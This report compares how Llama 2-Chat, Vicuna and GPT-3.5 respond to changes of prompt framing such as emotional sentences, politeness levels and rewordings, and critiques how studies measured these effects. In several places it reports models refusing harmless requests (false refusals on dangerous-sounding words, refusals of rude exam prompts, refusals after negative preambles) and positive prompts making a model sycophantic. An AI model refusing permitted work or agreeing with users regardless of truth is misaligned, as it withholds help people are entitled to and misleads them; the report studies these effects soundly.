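# How Llama 2, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 respond to prompt framing, and what their differences mean for evaluation

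## What are these three models, and what counts as a change of framing?

A language model is a program that takes in some text, the prompt, and computes which words are likely to follow. Prompt framing is the way a person words and lays out a request to the model, as distinct from what the request asks for. Someone who wants the model to classify a film review as positive or negative can ask politely or curtly, put the review before or after the question, or add that a job depends on the result. The model's answer may change with the framing even though the correct answer stays the same.

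A framing change alters how a request is presented without changing the task or its correct answer. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's output or score changes as a result. When OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT, it warned that the model could claim not to know the answer to a question, then answer correctly after a slight rewording (OpenAI, 2022).

This report compares Llama 2-Chat from Meta, Vicuna from the academic group LMSYS, and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. All three have long been superseded. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*, ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best model with downloadable weights, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the closed leaders. The older comparison is still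 useful because Meta and LMSYS described how they tuned their models, in one case from the same starting point, so a reader can ask which part of the training explains a difference in how the models respond.

### From base model to chat model

A base model is trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because many web pages contain lists of questions. Instruction tuning is further training that makes the model follow requests, and it comes in two forms.

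In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects example requests paired with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes afterwards and trains the model towards answers that people prefer. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, set out the steps. An annotator writes a prompt, sees two answers and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any answer a score, by minimising

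$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer, $y_r$ the rejected one, $r$ the reward model's score, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. The developer then adjusts the chat model so that its answers earn high scores, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as.

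This procedure doesn't directly reward a model for giving the same answer to two wordings of a question. SFT pairs one wording with one answer, and the RLHF comparison ranks two answers to the same prompt. Any consistency a chat model has across wordings must come from the variety of prompts in its training data or from the base model.

### Llama 2-Chat

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It trained the base models on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 90% of them from English text. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Meta began with public instruction data but found that much of it was of poor quality. It set aside millions of third-party examples and instead used 27,540 that it commissioned itself.

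The preference data was far larger, at 1,418,091 comparisons collected in 14 weekly batches. Touvron and colleagues trained two reward models on it, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two aims sometimes conflict. They produced five successive RLHF versions of the chat model. They used rejection sampling up to the fourth version, which meant drawing several answers to a prompt, keeping the one with the highest reward, and fine-tuning on it. After that they added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that updates the model step by step from its own scored answers. Only the 70B model generated samples for the rejection step. The smaller chat models were trained on its selected answers, so the 7B and 13B versions partly imitate it.

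Safety training matters to framing because Meta's annotators varied the style as well as the topic of the prompts they wrote to draw out harmful answers. The styles included misspelling, role play and psychological manipulation, such as appeals to authority. Llama 2-Chat was therefore trained on many oddly worded or pressuring prompts for which the preferred answer was cautious. Meta also generated answers with a safety instruction placed before the prompt, then trained the model to give those answers without the instruction.

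One side effect was false refusal, where the model declines a harmless request. It was rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but much more common on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous. Words such as "bomb" could trigger it. Benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with a scoring rule, normally count a refusal as a wrong answer. A framing change that makes Llama 2-Chat more likely to refuse would therefore look like a loss of ability.

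### Vicuna

LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) announced the model's first version on 30 March. A team of students and academics from Berkeley, Stanford and several other universities fine-tuned Meta's earlier LLaMA model on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT. They removed some inappropriate or low-quality conversations, split long ones to fit the model's context window, and computed the training loss only on the chatbot's replies. Training the 13-billion-parameter version took a day on eight processors and cost around $300.

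LMSYS fine-tuned Vicuna with SFT alone. It collected no human comparisons and trained no reward model, so Vicuna could benefit from ChatGPT's human feedback only through the text of ChatGPT's answers. There was no separate safety stage either, and LMSYS conceded that it had not sufficiently optimised the model for safety. The requests in the data came from real users, which presumably exposed Vicuna to a wide range of tones, from curt to effusive. Outsiders can't check how wide that range was, because LMSYS said it had no plan to release the dataset.

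"Vicuna" covers four releases on two different base models. The version list in FastChat, the group's code repository, gives the dates and bases:

| Release | Date | Base model | Sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 30 March 2023 | Llama 1 | 7B, 13B |
| v1.1 | 12 April 2023 | Llama 1 | 7B, 13B |
| v1.3 | 22 June 2023 | Llama 1 | 7B, 13B, 33B |
| v1.5 | 1 August 2023 | Llama 2 | 7B, 13B |

For v1.3 the team doubled the amount of ShareGPT data, and LMSYS's *Vicuna Model Card* puts the data for v1.5 at around 125,000 conversations. The last row of the table matters most because Vicuna v1.5 and Llama 2-Chat of the same size share a base model, so a difference between them comes from the tuning or the test. Earlier Vicuna versions also differ from Llama 2-Chat in their base model. They were built on Llama 1, whose 7B and 13B models were trained on half as many tokens as Llama 2. Meta's human evaluation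 of Llama 2-Chat used Vicuna v1.1 and v1.3, so it compared models with different bases. If a paper gives only the name "Vicuna", readers can't tell whether the models it compared shared a base.

### GPT-3.5

OpenAI built ChatGPT with SFT followed by RLHF. For SFT, OpenAI says, human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these dialogues with the data behind InstructGPT, its earlier instruction-following model, which was a version of GPT-3 tuned by RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that InstructGPT's training prompts included ones that people had typed into OpenAI's public test page. For RLHF, trainers ranked two or more answers to the same message, and OpenAI ran several rounds of PPO against the resulting reward models.

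The announcement doesn't give the number of examples or comparisons, or the model size. It describes the starting point only as a model in the GPT-3.5 series that finished training in early 2022. The Vicuna team's table of notable models lists ChatGPT's dataset as "N/A".

Researchers reach the model through an API, which lets a program send text to OpenAI's servers and get text back. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* presented gpt-3.5-turbo in March 2023 as the same model that ran in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the model in dated versions, beginning with gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, and the undated name pointed to whichever version OpenAI recommended at the time. Two papers on "ChatGPT" written a few months apart may therefore have tested different models. For example, Touvron and colleagues used the 0301 version, while Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used 0613 in *Large Language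 Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*.

Neither version is available any more. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists both as shut down on 13 September 2024 and gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for the last version, 0125. A later OpenAI list no longer includes GPT-3.5 among the models awaiting shutdown. Anyone with the hardware can still rerun an old experiment on the open-weight models, but comparisons with GPT-3.5 now depend on what researchers recorded at the time.

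### The chat template

Software wraps each user message in a chat template before passing it to a chat model. The template uses special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends, and it often includes a system text, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation. The template matters because the model's tuning examples all used one format, and a message in another format doesn't match any of them.

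*A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that Llama 2-Chat's template needs tags around the instruction and around the system text, markers for the beginning and end of the sequence, and the right spaces and line breaks. Vicuna's template changed between releases. According to FastChat, v0 separated turns with three hash signs, while v1.1 ended each of the model's answers with a special end marker, which made it easier for software to detect where an answer stops. Using the old template with the newer weights may produce text that continues past the answer.

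GPT-3.5 users don't make this choice, because OpenAI's servers convert the list of messages a program sends into the model's own markup. A careless test can therefore put the two open models at a disadvantage that GPT-3.5 doesn't face.

System texts also differ in content, and some of them overlap with the framings under study. Vicuna's standard text describes an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". Meta's text for Llama 2-Chat includes instructions to be respectful, honest and positive, and to explain why when a question makes no sense. With either text, a "please" in the user's message is added to a prompt that already mentions politeness or tone. In its human evaluation, Meta gave ChatGPT the Llama 2-Chat system text. When it repeated the test with no system text for ChatGPT, Llama 2-Chat 70B's win rate rose from 36% to 44%.

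### Four kinds of framing change

The experiments on these models fall into four groups.

- Added emotional or social sentences. Li and colleagues put "This is very important to my career" after an otherwise unchanged prompt.
- Changes of politeness. "Could you kindly solve this problem?" becomes "Solve this, if you're even capable of it."
- Rewordings and layouts with the same meaning. "What is the capital of Peru?" becomes "Name Peru's capital city", or the answer options carry numbers instead of letters.
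- Framings that sway people. A neutral question about whether a country has grown more united becomes one that opens with "Wouldn't you agree", or a question about whether to "allow" something becomes one about whether to "forbid" it.

The last group comes from research on opinion surveys, where small changes of wording shift people's answers in consistent directions. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested language models for five of these effects. The survey questions have no correct answer, so the definition of a framing change has to be loosened to include any change that keeps the subject of the question the same. The paper also tested typing errors and scrambled letters, which do not shift people's answers and belong with the rewordings.

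Adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt changes what the model has to write, so it is a new instruction and falls outside the definition of a change of framing. Adding worked examples also falls outside it. Some of the eleven "emotional" sentences that Li and colleagues wrote are close to being instructions too. A few use phrases such as "take another look", which is hard to distinguish from a plain request to check the answer. If such a sentence raises a score, emotion may have had little to do with the increase.

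### What a study can measure

Suppose a model $m$ gets the score $s(m,p)$ on some benchmark when the questions use the prompt wording $p$. The simplest measure is the signed effect of one change, the score with the new wording minus the score with the old:

$$\Delta = s(m,p') - s(m,p)$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the change helped. Survey questions have no score, so Tjuatja and colleagues drew 50 answers to each version of a question and counted how often the relevant option was chosen. They subtracted one version's count from the other's, averaged the differences over all the question pairs, and tested whether the average differed from zero. Averages of this kind can hide changes in individual answers. If a rude prompt turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the score stays the same.

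Spread is the best score minus the worst over a set of equivalent prompts. It doesn't show whether a particular change of framing raises or lowers the score. It also depends on how many prompts the researcher tried, because adding a prompt can widen the spread but never narrow it. A 10-point spread over five prompts therefore doesn't indicate the same sensitivity as a 10-point spread over fifty.

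Neither measure shows whether two models score best on the same prompts. The invented scores below show why that matters.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 64 | 68 | 64 | 8 |
| Model B | 58 | 62 | 66 | 62 | 8 |
| Model C | 66 | 62 | 58 | 62 | 8 |

Models B and C have the same mean and the same spread. Model A beats B by 2 points on every prompt, but it loses to C by 6 on the first prompt and beats it by 10 on the third. The model-by-prompt interaction is the part of a score that arises because a prompt suits one model better than another. It is zero between A and B and large between A and C, and a study that reports only spreads would not show it.

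Chance also affects all of these measures. Chat models usually generate each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. OpenAI mentioned this alongside ChatGPT's sensitivity to phrasing. A difference between framings is meaningful only if it exceeds this run-to-run variation, which may differ between models. A setting called the temperature controls the amount of randomness, and Li and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 at a temperature of 0.7 but left Vicuna at its default.

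## Do emotional phrases change the open models' scores more than GPT-3.5's?

Two linked studies, one of encouraging sentences (2023) and one of discouraging sentences (2024), ran Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 on the same 45 tasks. The sentences usually shifted the open models' average scores more than GPT-3.5's, but in about a third of the comparisons GPT-3.5's scores shifted more. The same kind of sentence could raise a model's score in one test and lower it in another. The two papers' headline gains are larger than these average shifts because they come from the best of ten or eleven sentences.

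### Encouraging sentences

In the 2023 study, Li and colleagues added one of 11 sentences to the end of an ordinary prompt and called the method EmotionPrompt. They based the sentences on psychological research into motivation. One stresses the task's importance ("This is very important to my career"), and another offers encouragement ("Believe in your abilities and strive for excellence"). A third is only a request for a confidence score alongside the answer, and a fourth adds to this a request for reasons and a mention of the speaker's career.

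The six models tested were Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 13B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and two earlier open models, Flan-T5-Large and BLOOM. The Instruction Induction benchmark had 24 easy tasks, such as giving the first letter of a word or adding two numbers, most with 100 test items. Another 21 tasks came from BIG-Bench, a harder collection on which random guessing scores 0 and a human expert scores 100. The table gives zero-shot accuracy on Instruction Induction, meaning that the prompts contained no worked examples.

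| Model | Original prompt | Average over 11 sentences | Best sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 44.91 | 50.56 | 54.49 |
| Llama 2 | 33.46 | 35.95 | 39.46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.20 | 76.85 | 79.52 |
| GPT-4 | 80.75 | 78.96 | 81.60 |

On average, the emotional phrases raised Vicuna's score by 5.65 points, Llama 2's by 2.49 and GPT-3.5's by 1.65. They lowered GPT-4's score by 1.79 points, and BLOOM and Flan-T5-Large also scored lower. The mean across all six models rose from 51.65 to 51.98.

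The paper ranks the models by "relative gain", which is the score with the best emotional sentence minus the score with the original prompt. The gain is 9.58 for Vicuna, 6.00 for Llama 2, 4.32 for GPT-3.5 and 0.85 for GPT-4. This measure favors the emotional prompts because it compares a single original prompt with the best of eleven emotional ones, chosen after the test scores were known.

An invented case shows how much this can matter. Suppose that none of the 11 sentences has any effect, and that random generation alone moves a model's score on a task by a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2 points around its true value $\mu$. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of the eleven will on average be

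$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(s_1,\dots,s_{11})\big] \approx \mu + 1.59\,\sigma$$

or about 3.2 points above the true value. Averaging over 24 tasks doesn't remove this excess if the researcher picks a separate winner for each task, since every task contributes its own lucky sentence. If the researcher picks one winner for all 24 tasks together, the noise in the average is much smaller and the excess falls to about 0.65 points. The paper's definition can be read either way.

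The effect of picking the best sentence is clearest for GPT-4, which has a positive relative gain even though the sentences lowered its score on average. Picking the best sentence also accounts for 3.93 of Vicuna's 9.58 points, 3.51 of Llama 2's 6.00 and 2.67 of GPT-3.5's 4.32. Some of that gain may be real, since one sentence may suit a task better than another. Testing this would require choosing the sentence on one set of questions and scoring it on another. There is some reason to doubt that the best sentence on one set would also do well on another, because the career sentence did best on Instruction Induction but poorly on BIG-Bench.

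The paper's headline figures also use the best sentence. Its 8.00% improvement on Instruction Induction matches the mean of four best-sentence gains, one for each combination of human-written or machine-written prompts, with or without worked examples. Its 115% improvement on BIG-Bench matches the mean of a 17% gain on human-written prompts and a 213% gain on machine-written ones, where the starting score was only 2.39 out of 100. With the average sentence, the gain on the human-written BIG-Bench prompts was about 4%.

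Li and colleagues also found that relative gain grew as they raised the temperature, which they took to mean that emotional prompts work better at high temperatures. But if scores get noisier as temperature rises, choosing the best of several would produce the same pattern even if the emotional phrases had no effect.

### Discouraging sentences

In *NegativePrompt*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with ten discouraging sentences but left out BLOOM. Most of the sentences belittle the model, for example "Perhaps this task is just beyond your skill set", but three express the speaker's own jealousy, regret or boredom. Wang and colleagues expected such remarks to improve the models' performance, as criticism sometimes does with people.

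The next table gives the average change in each study. "Few-shot" means that five worked examples followed the prompt, both with and without the emotional phrase. Changes are comparable only within a study, because the same model's starting scores differ widely between the two papers (33.46 and 54.85 for Llama 2 on zero-shot Instruction Induction).

| Sentences and test | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
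|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging, Instruction Induction, zero-shot | +5.65 | +2.49 | +1.65 | −1.79 |
| Encouraging, Instruction Induction, few-shot | +0.12 | +3.12 | +2.09 | +1.99 |
| Encouraging, BIG-Bench | +1.26 | +1.50 | +0.81 | +1.18 |
| Discouraging, Instruction Induction, zero-shot | −4.58 | −0.67 | −2.51 | +0.36 |
| Discouraging, Instruction Induction, few-shot | +8.08 | +6.28 | +4.29 | +2.33 |
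| Discouraging, BIG-Bench | −1.93 | +3.00 | +3.23 | +2.18 |

Vicuna's and Llama 2's scores each changed more than GPT-3.5's in four of the six rows. These counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because the rows reuse the same tasks and neither paper's results table gives margins of error. In the zero-shot test, discouraging phrases barely changed Llama 2's score (54.85 to 54.18) but lowered GPT-3.5's by 2.51 points (75.49 to 72.98).

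The direction of the effect is even less stable than its size. On Instruction Induction, discouraging sentences lowered all three chat models' scores without worked examples and raised them with examples. On BIG-Bench, where Wang and colleagues gave no examples, the sentences lowered Vicuna's score but raised Llama 2's and GPT-3.5's. The effect on Instruction Induction may have reversed because examples show a model what an answer should look like, making it less likely to reply to the insult and neglect the task. That would explain why the loss disappears, but not why Vicuna finished 8 points above its original few-shot score. Wang and colleagues suggest that the sentences help models adapt to the details of a task. Both papers' evidence on mechanism comes from measuring which words influenced Flan-T5-Large's output, so it isn't direct evidence about the three chat models.

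Picking the best sentence for each task also raises the scores for the discouraging sentences. Vicuna's zero-shot average fell from 43.64 to 39.06 with these sentences, but its score was 56.89 when Wang and colleagues took the best one for each task. The best score was higher than the average by 17.83 points for Vicuna, 10.14 for Llama 2, 6.77 for GPT-3.5 and 1.71 for GPT-4. This is probably the best evidence in the two papers that the open models' scores are less steady. It doesn't show that emotion is the cause, because a model whose answers vary more from run to run would show the same gap if the researchers sent it the original prompt ten times.

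*The Good, The Bad, and Why* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested negative text beyond discouragement, using 36 texts intended to lower scores, many of them bad news such as "Your friend Bob is dead". These texts lowered performance by 10.13% on understanding tasks and 12.30% on reasoning tasks, while 21 encouraging texts raised it by 13.88% and 11.76%. The figures pool several models, including Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they don't show which one reacted most, but they conflict with any general claim that negative emotion helps.

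The same paper found that added text can raise scores without being readable as encouragement, which is hard to explain by emotion. The researchers averaged Llama 2-Chat 13B's internal representations of their encouraging texts and converted the average back into text. The result was a meaningless string of word fragments, but adding it to a prompt could also raise scores.

### When an empty answer counts as truthful

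Both studies also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions written to elicit common falsehoods. Two other language models are trained to classify each answer, one as true or not and the other as informative or not. Li and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Vicuna and Flan-T5-Large this way, but not Llama 2. The table shows some of their results as shares of all answers.

| Addition to the question | GPT-3.5 true | GPT-3.5 informative | Vicuna true | Vicuna informative |
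|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Instruction to think step by step | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Request for a confidence score | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| "This is very important to my career" | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| "Are you sure?" | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Average over the 11 sentences | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.05 |

With emotional phrases added, GPT-3.5's truthfulness and its share of informative answers both rose on average. Vicuna's truthfulness rose by about the same amount as GPT-3.5's, from 0.77 to 0.82, but its share of informative answers fell from 0.32 to 0.05. It gave no informative answers with five of the eleven phrases.

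Vicuna scored 1.00 for truth and 0.00 for information when the prompt included a question about whether this was its final answer and a suggestion to take another look. These scores are compatible because an answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false. If someone asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, "no" is true and informative, "yes" is false, and "I have no comment" is true and uninformative. A model that gave that last answer to all 817 questions would get the same scores as Vicuna.

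A more useful measure is the share of answers that are both true and informative. The table doesn't give it, but it can't exceed the smaller of the two separate shares. So for Vicuna it was at most 0.32 with the original question and at most 0.05 on average with an added sentence. Anyone using Vicuna to get answers would have been worse off adding one of these sentences.

Emotion is unlikely to be the reason. "Let's think step by step" contains no emotion, and it had almost the same effect on Vicuna as the career sentence. It seems that nearly any sentence after the question could stop Vicuna 13B from answering it, perhaps because the model replied to the last thing in the prompt. The results from asking for a confidence score fit that guess, since Vicuna's answers were then mostly neither true nor informative, which is how a bare number might be rated.

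The paper nonetheless reports average improvements of 19% in truthfulness and 12% in informativeness across its three models. Those figures match the improvements calculated by taking the best score on each measure separately, even where the two scores came from different sentences. GPT-3.5's best informativeness score, 0.94, came from the confidence request, which cut its truthfulness to 0.61.

Wang and colleagues found that discouraging sentences moved Vicuna's scores in the same direction. The share of its answers that were true rose from 0.39 to 0.47, while the share that were informative fell from 0.31 to 0.21. GPT-3.5 barely changed, going from 0.72 to 0.74 for true answers and from 0.34 to 0.31 for informative ones. Vicuna's drop in informative answers is one of the few differences between the models that appear in both studies.

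### Emotion questionnaires

A different kind of experiment put Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 in the opposite order. *Emotionally Numb or Empathetic?* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2023) introduced EmotionBench, which measures how a described situation changes a model's answers to an emotion questionnaire. The benchmark includes 428 situations that psychologists had used to provoke anger, anxiety, guilt and five other negative emotions. The model first rates 20 feelings, such as "excited" or "upset", from 1 to 5. It is then told to imagine being in one of the situations and rates the feelings again. The ratings add up to a positive score and a negative score, each between 10 and 50.

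Llama 2-Chat's positive score fell less than the GPT models' scores did. It fell by 4.1 points in the 7B size and 7.8 in the 13B size, compared with 15.4 for GPT-3.5 and 27.6 for GPT-4. Llama 2's drop was also closer to the 5.1 points that Huang and colleagues recorded among 1,266 human participants. The negative scores follow a different order. Llama 2-Chat 13B's rose by 7.0 points and GPT-4's by 22.2, while GPT-3.5's showed no significant overall change. GPT-3.5's negative score moved slightly in individual situations, rising by 3.1 for depressing ones and falling by 3.2 for frustrating ones, for example, but these changes cancelled out in the average.

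A model generates these numbers as text when told to imagine something, so they don't establish that it feels anything. They are also a poor measure of accuracy, since the questionnaire has no right answers. The 7B model had trouble following the questionnaire's instructions, so its small shift may be partly due to confusion. A small shift isn't typical of Meta's later models either, as the positive score of Llama 3.1 8B fell by 24.7 points.

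In one follow-up, Huang and colleagues tested whether the situations affected other behaviour by asking GPT-3.5 to describe various demographic groups, with and without a situation placed before the request. It never refused without a situation, but it refused 12.5% of the time after a positive or neutral one and 29.5% of the time after a negative one. An emotional preamble can therefore change whether GPT-3.5 answers, even if it has little effect on the accuracy of its answers.

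### Newer models

By 2026 researchers were finding much smaller effects from emotional sentences in larger models. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks. They set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the run-to-run variation that obscures results in the earlier studies. Most scores stayed close to those without the added sentence. Scores varied most on SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, where the same emotion could raise one model's score and lower another's.

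On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, they also compared an emotional sentence with a paraphrase of the question. The ranges below cover the six emotions.

| Model | Original accuracy | With an emotional sentence first | With the question paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.97 | 94.62 to 95.42 | 88.36 to 93.47 |
| GPT-OSS | 94.67 | 92.87 to 94.90 | 86.96 to 92.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95.00 | 94.62 to 95.12 | 87.18 to 93.32 |
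| Qwen3 14B | 93.93 | 93.74 to 94.15 | 86.66 to 92.65 |

No emotional sentence changed a score by as much as 2 points, wherever it appeared in the prompt. Paraphrasing lowered scores by 1.3 to 7.8 points. All four models scored lowest on the paraphrases made for the "surprise" condition, perhaps because they made the problems less clear. Even without those paraphrases, paraphrasing usually lowered scores more than emotional sentences did.

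Zhao and colleagues varied the strength of the wording from "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and found only small, inconsistent changes in scores. The conclusion was the same whether people or GPT-4o wrote the sentences.

A fairer test of the idea behind "best sentence" scores used a small network that learned from training questions which of the six emotions tended to help with which kind of question. The network chose one emotion for each new question before the model answered. On five benchmarks, this did at least as well as the average fixed emotion, and often better. Matching the emotion to the question may therefore help, but the gains were modest and no single emotion helped everywhere.

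Emotional prompts can also have harmful effects that accuracy scores don't measure. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model* (2026) found that joyful and encouraging prompts tended to raise GPT-4o mini's accuracy, but all the positive prompts made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user whether or not the user was right. The study tested only that model, which had also written some of the prompts.

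Telling a model to be warm is a stronger intervention than adding an emotional sentence. It also changes what the model has to write, so it isn't strictly a framing change. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, wrote a detailed instruction for making answers caring and informal without changing any facts. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, adapted that instruction as a system prompt and compared it with a plain one that asked for direct, concise answers.

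| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini, plain to warm | Llama 3.1 8B, plain to warm |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 0.756 to 0.732 | 0.550 to 0.426 |
| Medical-o1 (medical reasoning) | 0.609 to 0.633 | 0.434 to 0.217 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.820 to 0.809 | 0.743 to 0.579 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.915 to 0.846 | 0.390 to 0.646 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.732 to 0.620 | 0.664 to 0.692 |

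With the warm instruction, Llama 3.1 8B answered 62 fewer of the 500 MedQA questions correctly, and GPT-4o-mini answered 12 fewer. Llama's drop is too large to be chance, but GPT-4o-mini's could easily be. The small open model looks far more fragile on the medical tests and TruthfulQA, but not on TriviaQA, where GPT-4o-mini lost 11 points and Llama gained 3.

Llama's 26-point gain in mathematics can't be attributed to warmth alone, because switching from the plain instruction to the warm one changed the likely length of the answer as well as the tone. The plain instruction asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged Llama from writing out its working. The warm instruction was long and detailed, and Shi and colleagues suggest that this helped Llama organise its reasoning.

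Shi and colleagues also tested the simpler case of a user adding a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to a factual question. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose by 11 points on GSM8K and fell by 14 on Medical-o1, where it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering the medical question. An 8B version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 6 points on each. These shifts are several times larger than those Zhao and colleagues measured on GSM8K, although all the models in both comparisons have open weights. A model's size or general ability is therefore more likely to explain its sensitivity to emotional text than whether it is open or proprietary, though the two studies also worded their sentences and instructions differently.

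## Does a rude prompt lower Llama 2's score more than GPT-3.5's?

A prompt that combined an insult with a threat lowered Llama 2-Chat's score on an English exam far more than GPT-3.5's. Milder changes in politeness had much more similar effects on the two models. *Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested both models and GPT-4, but not Vicuna, on exam questions, news summaries and a test for stereotypes.

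### Eight levels of politeness

Two of the researchers first wrote prompts at four levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. Two or three native speakers of each language helped them extend the scale to eight levels. To check the order, native speakers then ranked the prompts in a questionnaire. For the English exam, the level 8 prompt, which is the most polite, begins "Could you please answer the question below?" Level 4 is a plain command, and the level 1 prompt includes "you scum bag" and "you know what will happen if I see any reasons".

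For the English exam, Yin and colleagues used 5,700 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. They counted an answer as correct if the number of the correct option appeared anywhere in the model's response. The last column below shows Llama 2-Chat's base model.

| Level | Wording about reasons | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Llama 2 70B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
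| 8 | "you don't need to provide any" | 60.02 | 75.82 | 55.11 | 54.72 |
| 7 | "you don't have to provide any" | 58.32 | 78.74 | 55.26 | 54.84 |
| 6 | "No need for any" | 57.96 | 78.56 | 52.23 | 54.75 |
| 5 | "without reasons" | 58.07 | 78.21 | 50.82 | 53.74 |
| 4 | "Do not give reasons" | 57.86 | 79.09 | 51.74 | 52.32 |
| 3 | "You cannot give any" | 59.44 | 73.86 | 49.02 | 53.51 |
| 2 | "Never give reasons" | 57.14 | 76.56 | 51.28 | 54.09 |
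| 1 | A threat if any appear | 51.93 | 76.47 | 28.44 | 51.19 |

Llama 2-Chat's score fell 26.67 points from level 8 to level 1, while GPT-3.5's fell 8.09. GPT-4 scored slightly higher at level 1 than at level 8, and it scored lowest at level 3, where the prompt contains no insult.

Most of the loss came in the last step, from level 2 to level 1, when Llama 2-Chat's score fell by 22.84 points and GPT-3.5's by 5.21. The people who ranked the English prompts saw little difference between those two levels, giving them average ranks of 2.51 and 2.00 on the eight-point scale. The drop therefore probably has more to do with the insult or the threat itself than with how rude people found the prompts.

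### What remains without the insult

From level 8 to level 2, Llama 2-Chat lost 3.83 points and GPT-3.5 lost 2.88. A straight line fitted to these seven levels falls by about 0.9 points per step for Llama 2-Chat and by 0.2 to 0.3 for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the base model. Llama 2-Chat still looks more sensitive, but the difference is now a few points.

Some of the movement between levels is chance. If the questions are a random sample, a score near 50% on 5,700 of them has a standard error of

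$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{5700}} \approx 0.0066$$

or about 0.7 points. Llama 2-Chat's loss of 3.83 points is too large to put down to this, while a change of a point between neighbouring levels could easily be noise.

The experiment's main weakness is that it uses only one wording for each politeness level. A low score at level 3 may reflect the prompt's politeness or something else about its wording. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they found it extremely hard to vary the prompts while keeping such fine distinctions in politeness.

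As the column on reasons shows, the polite prompts let the model explain its answer, while the ruder ones forbid it. Llama 2-Chat scored best at levels 7 and 8, where an explanation was optional. Writing an explanation may help the model work out the answer. A longer reply also has more chances to contain the correct number, which was enough to be marked correct. Either effect could raise scores for polite prompts even if politeness made no difference. A better test would use several wordings at each level and keep the instruction about reasons the same throughout.

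### Did Llama 2 refuse to answer?

Refusals are the most likely cause of the sharp drop at level 1. The paper's appendix quotes an MMLU reply in which Llama 2-Chat refused to answer because the question contained threatening language and derogatory terms. It also quotes a GPT-3.5 refusal, where the only explanation was that the model couldn't answer in the requested format. Neither reply contains an answer, so both would count as wrong.

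Yin and colleagues don't report how many exam questions each model refused. A rough estimate is possible if Llama 2-Chat refused a share $r$ of the questions at level 1 and answered the rest as accurately as at level 2:

$$28.44 = (1-r) \times 51.28, \qquad r \approx 0.45$$

The same calculation gives about 9% for GPT-3.5. But random guessing on four options scores 25%, so Llama 2-Chat could also have scored 28.44 by answering every question at little better than chance. We would need to count the refusals to know which happened.

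The stereotype test gives more direct evidence of refusals. The researchers showed each model pairs of sentences that differed only in the group they mentioned, and asked it to label each sentence positive, neutral or negative. Their bias index is the percentage of pairs whose two sentences got different labels, counting a refusal as a fourth label. At the rudest level, GPT-3.5 often refused both sentences of a pair, while Llama 2-Chat tended to refuse only one.

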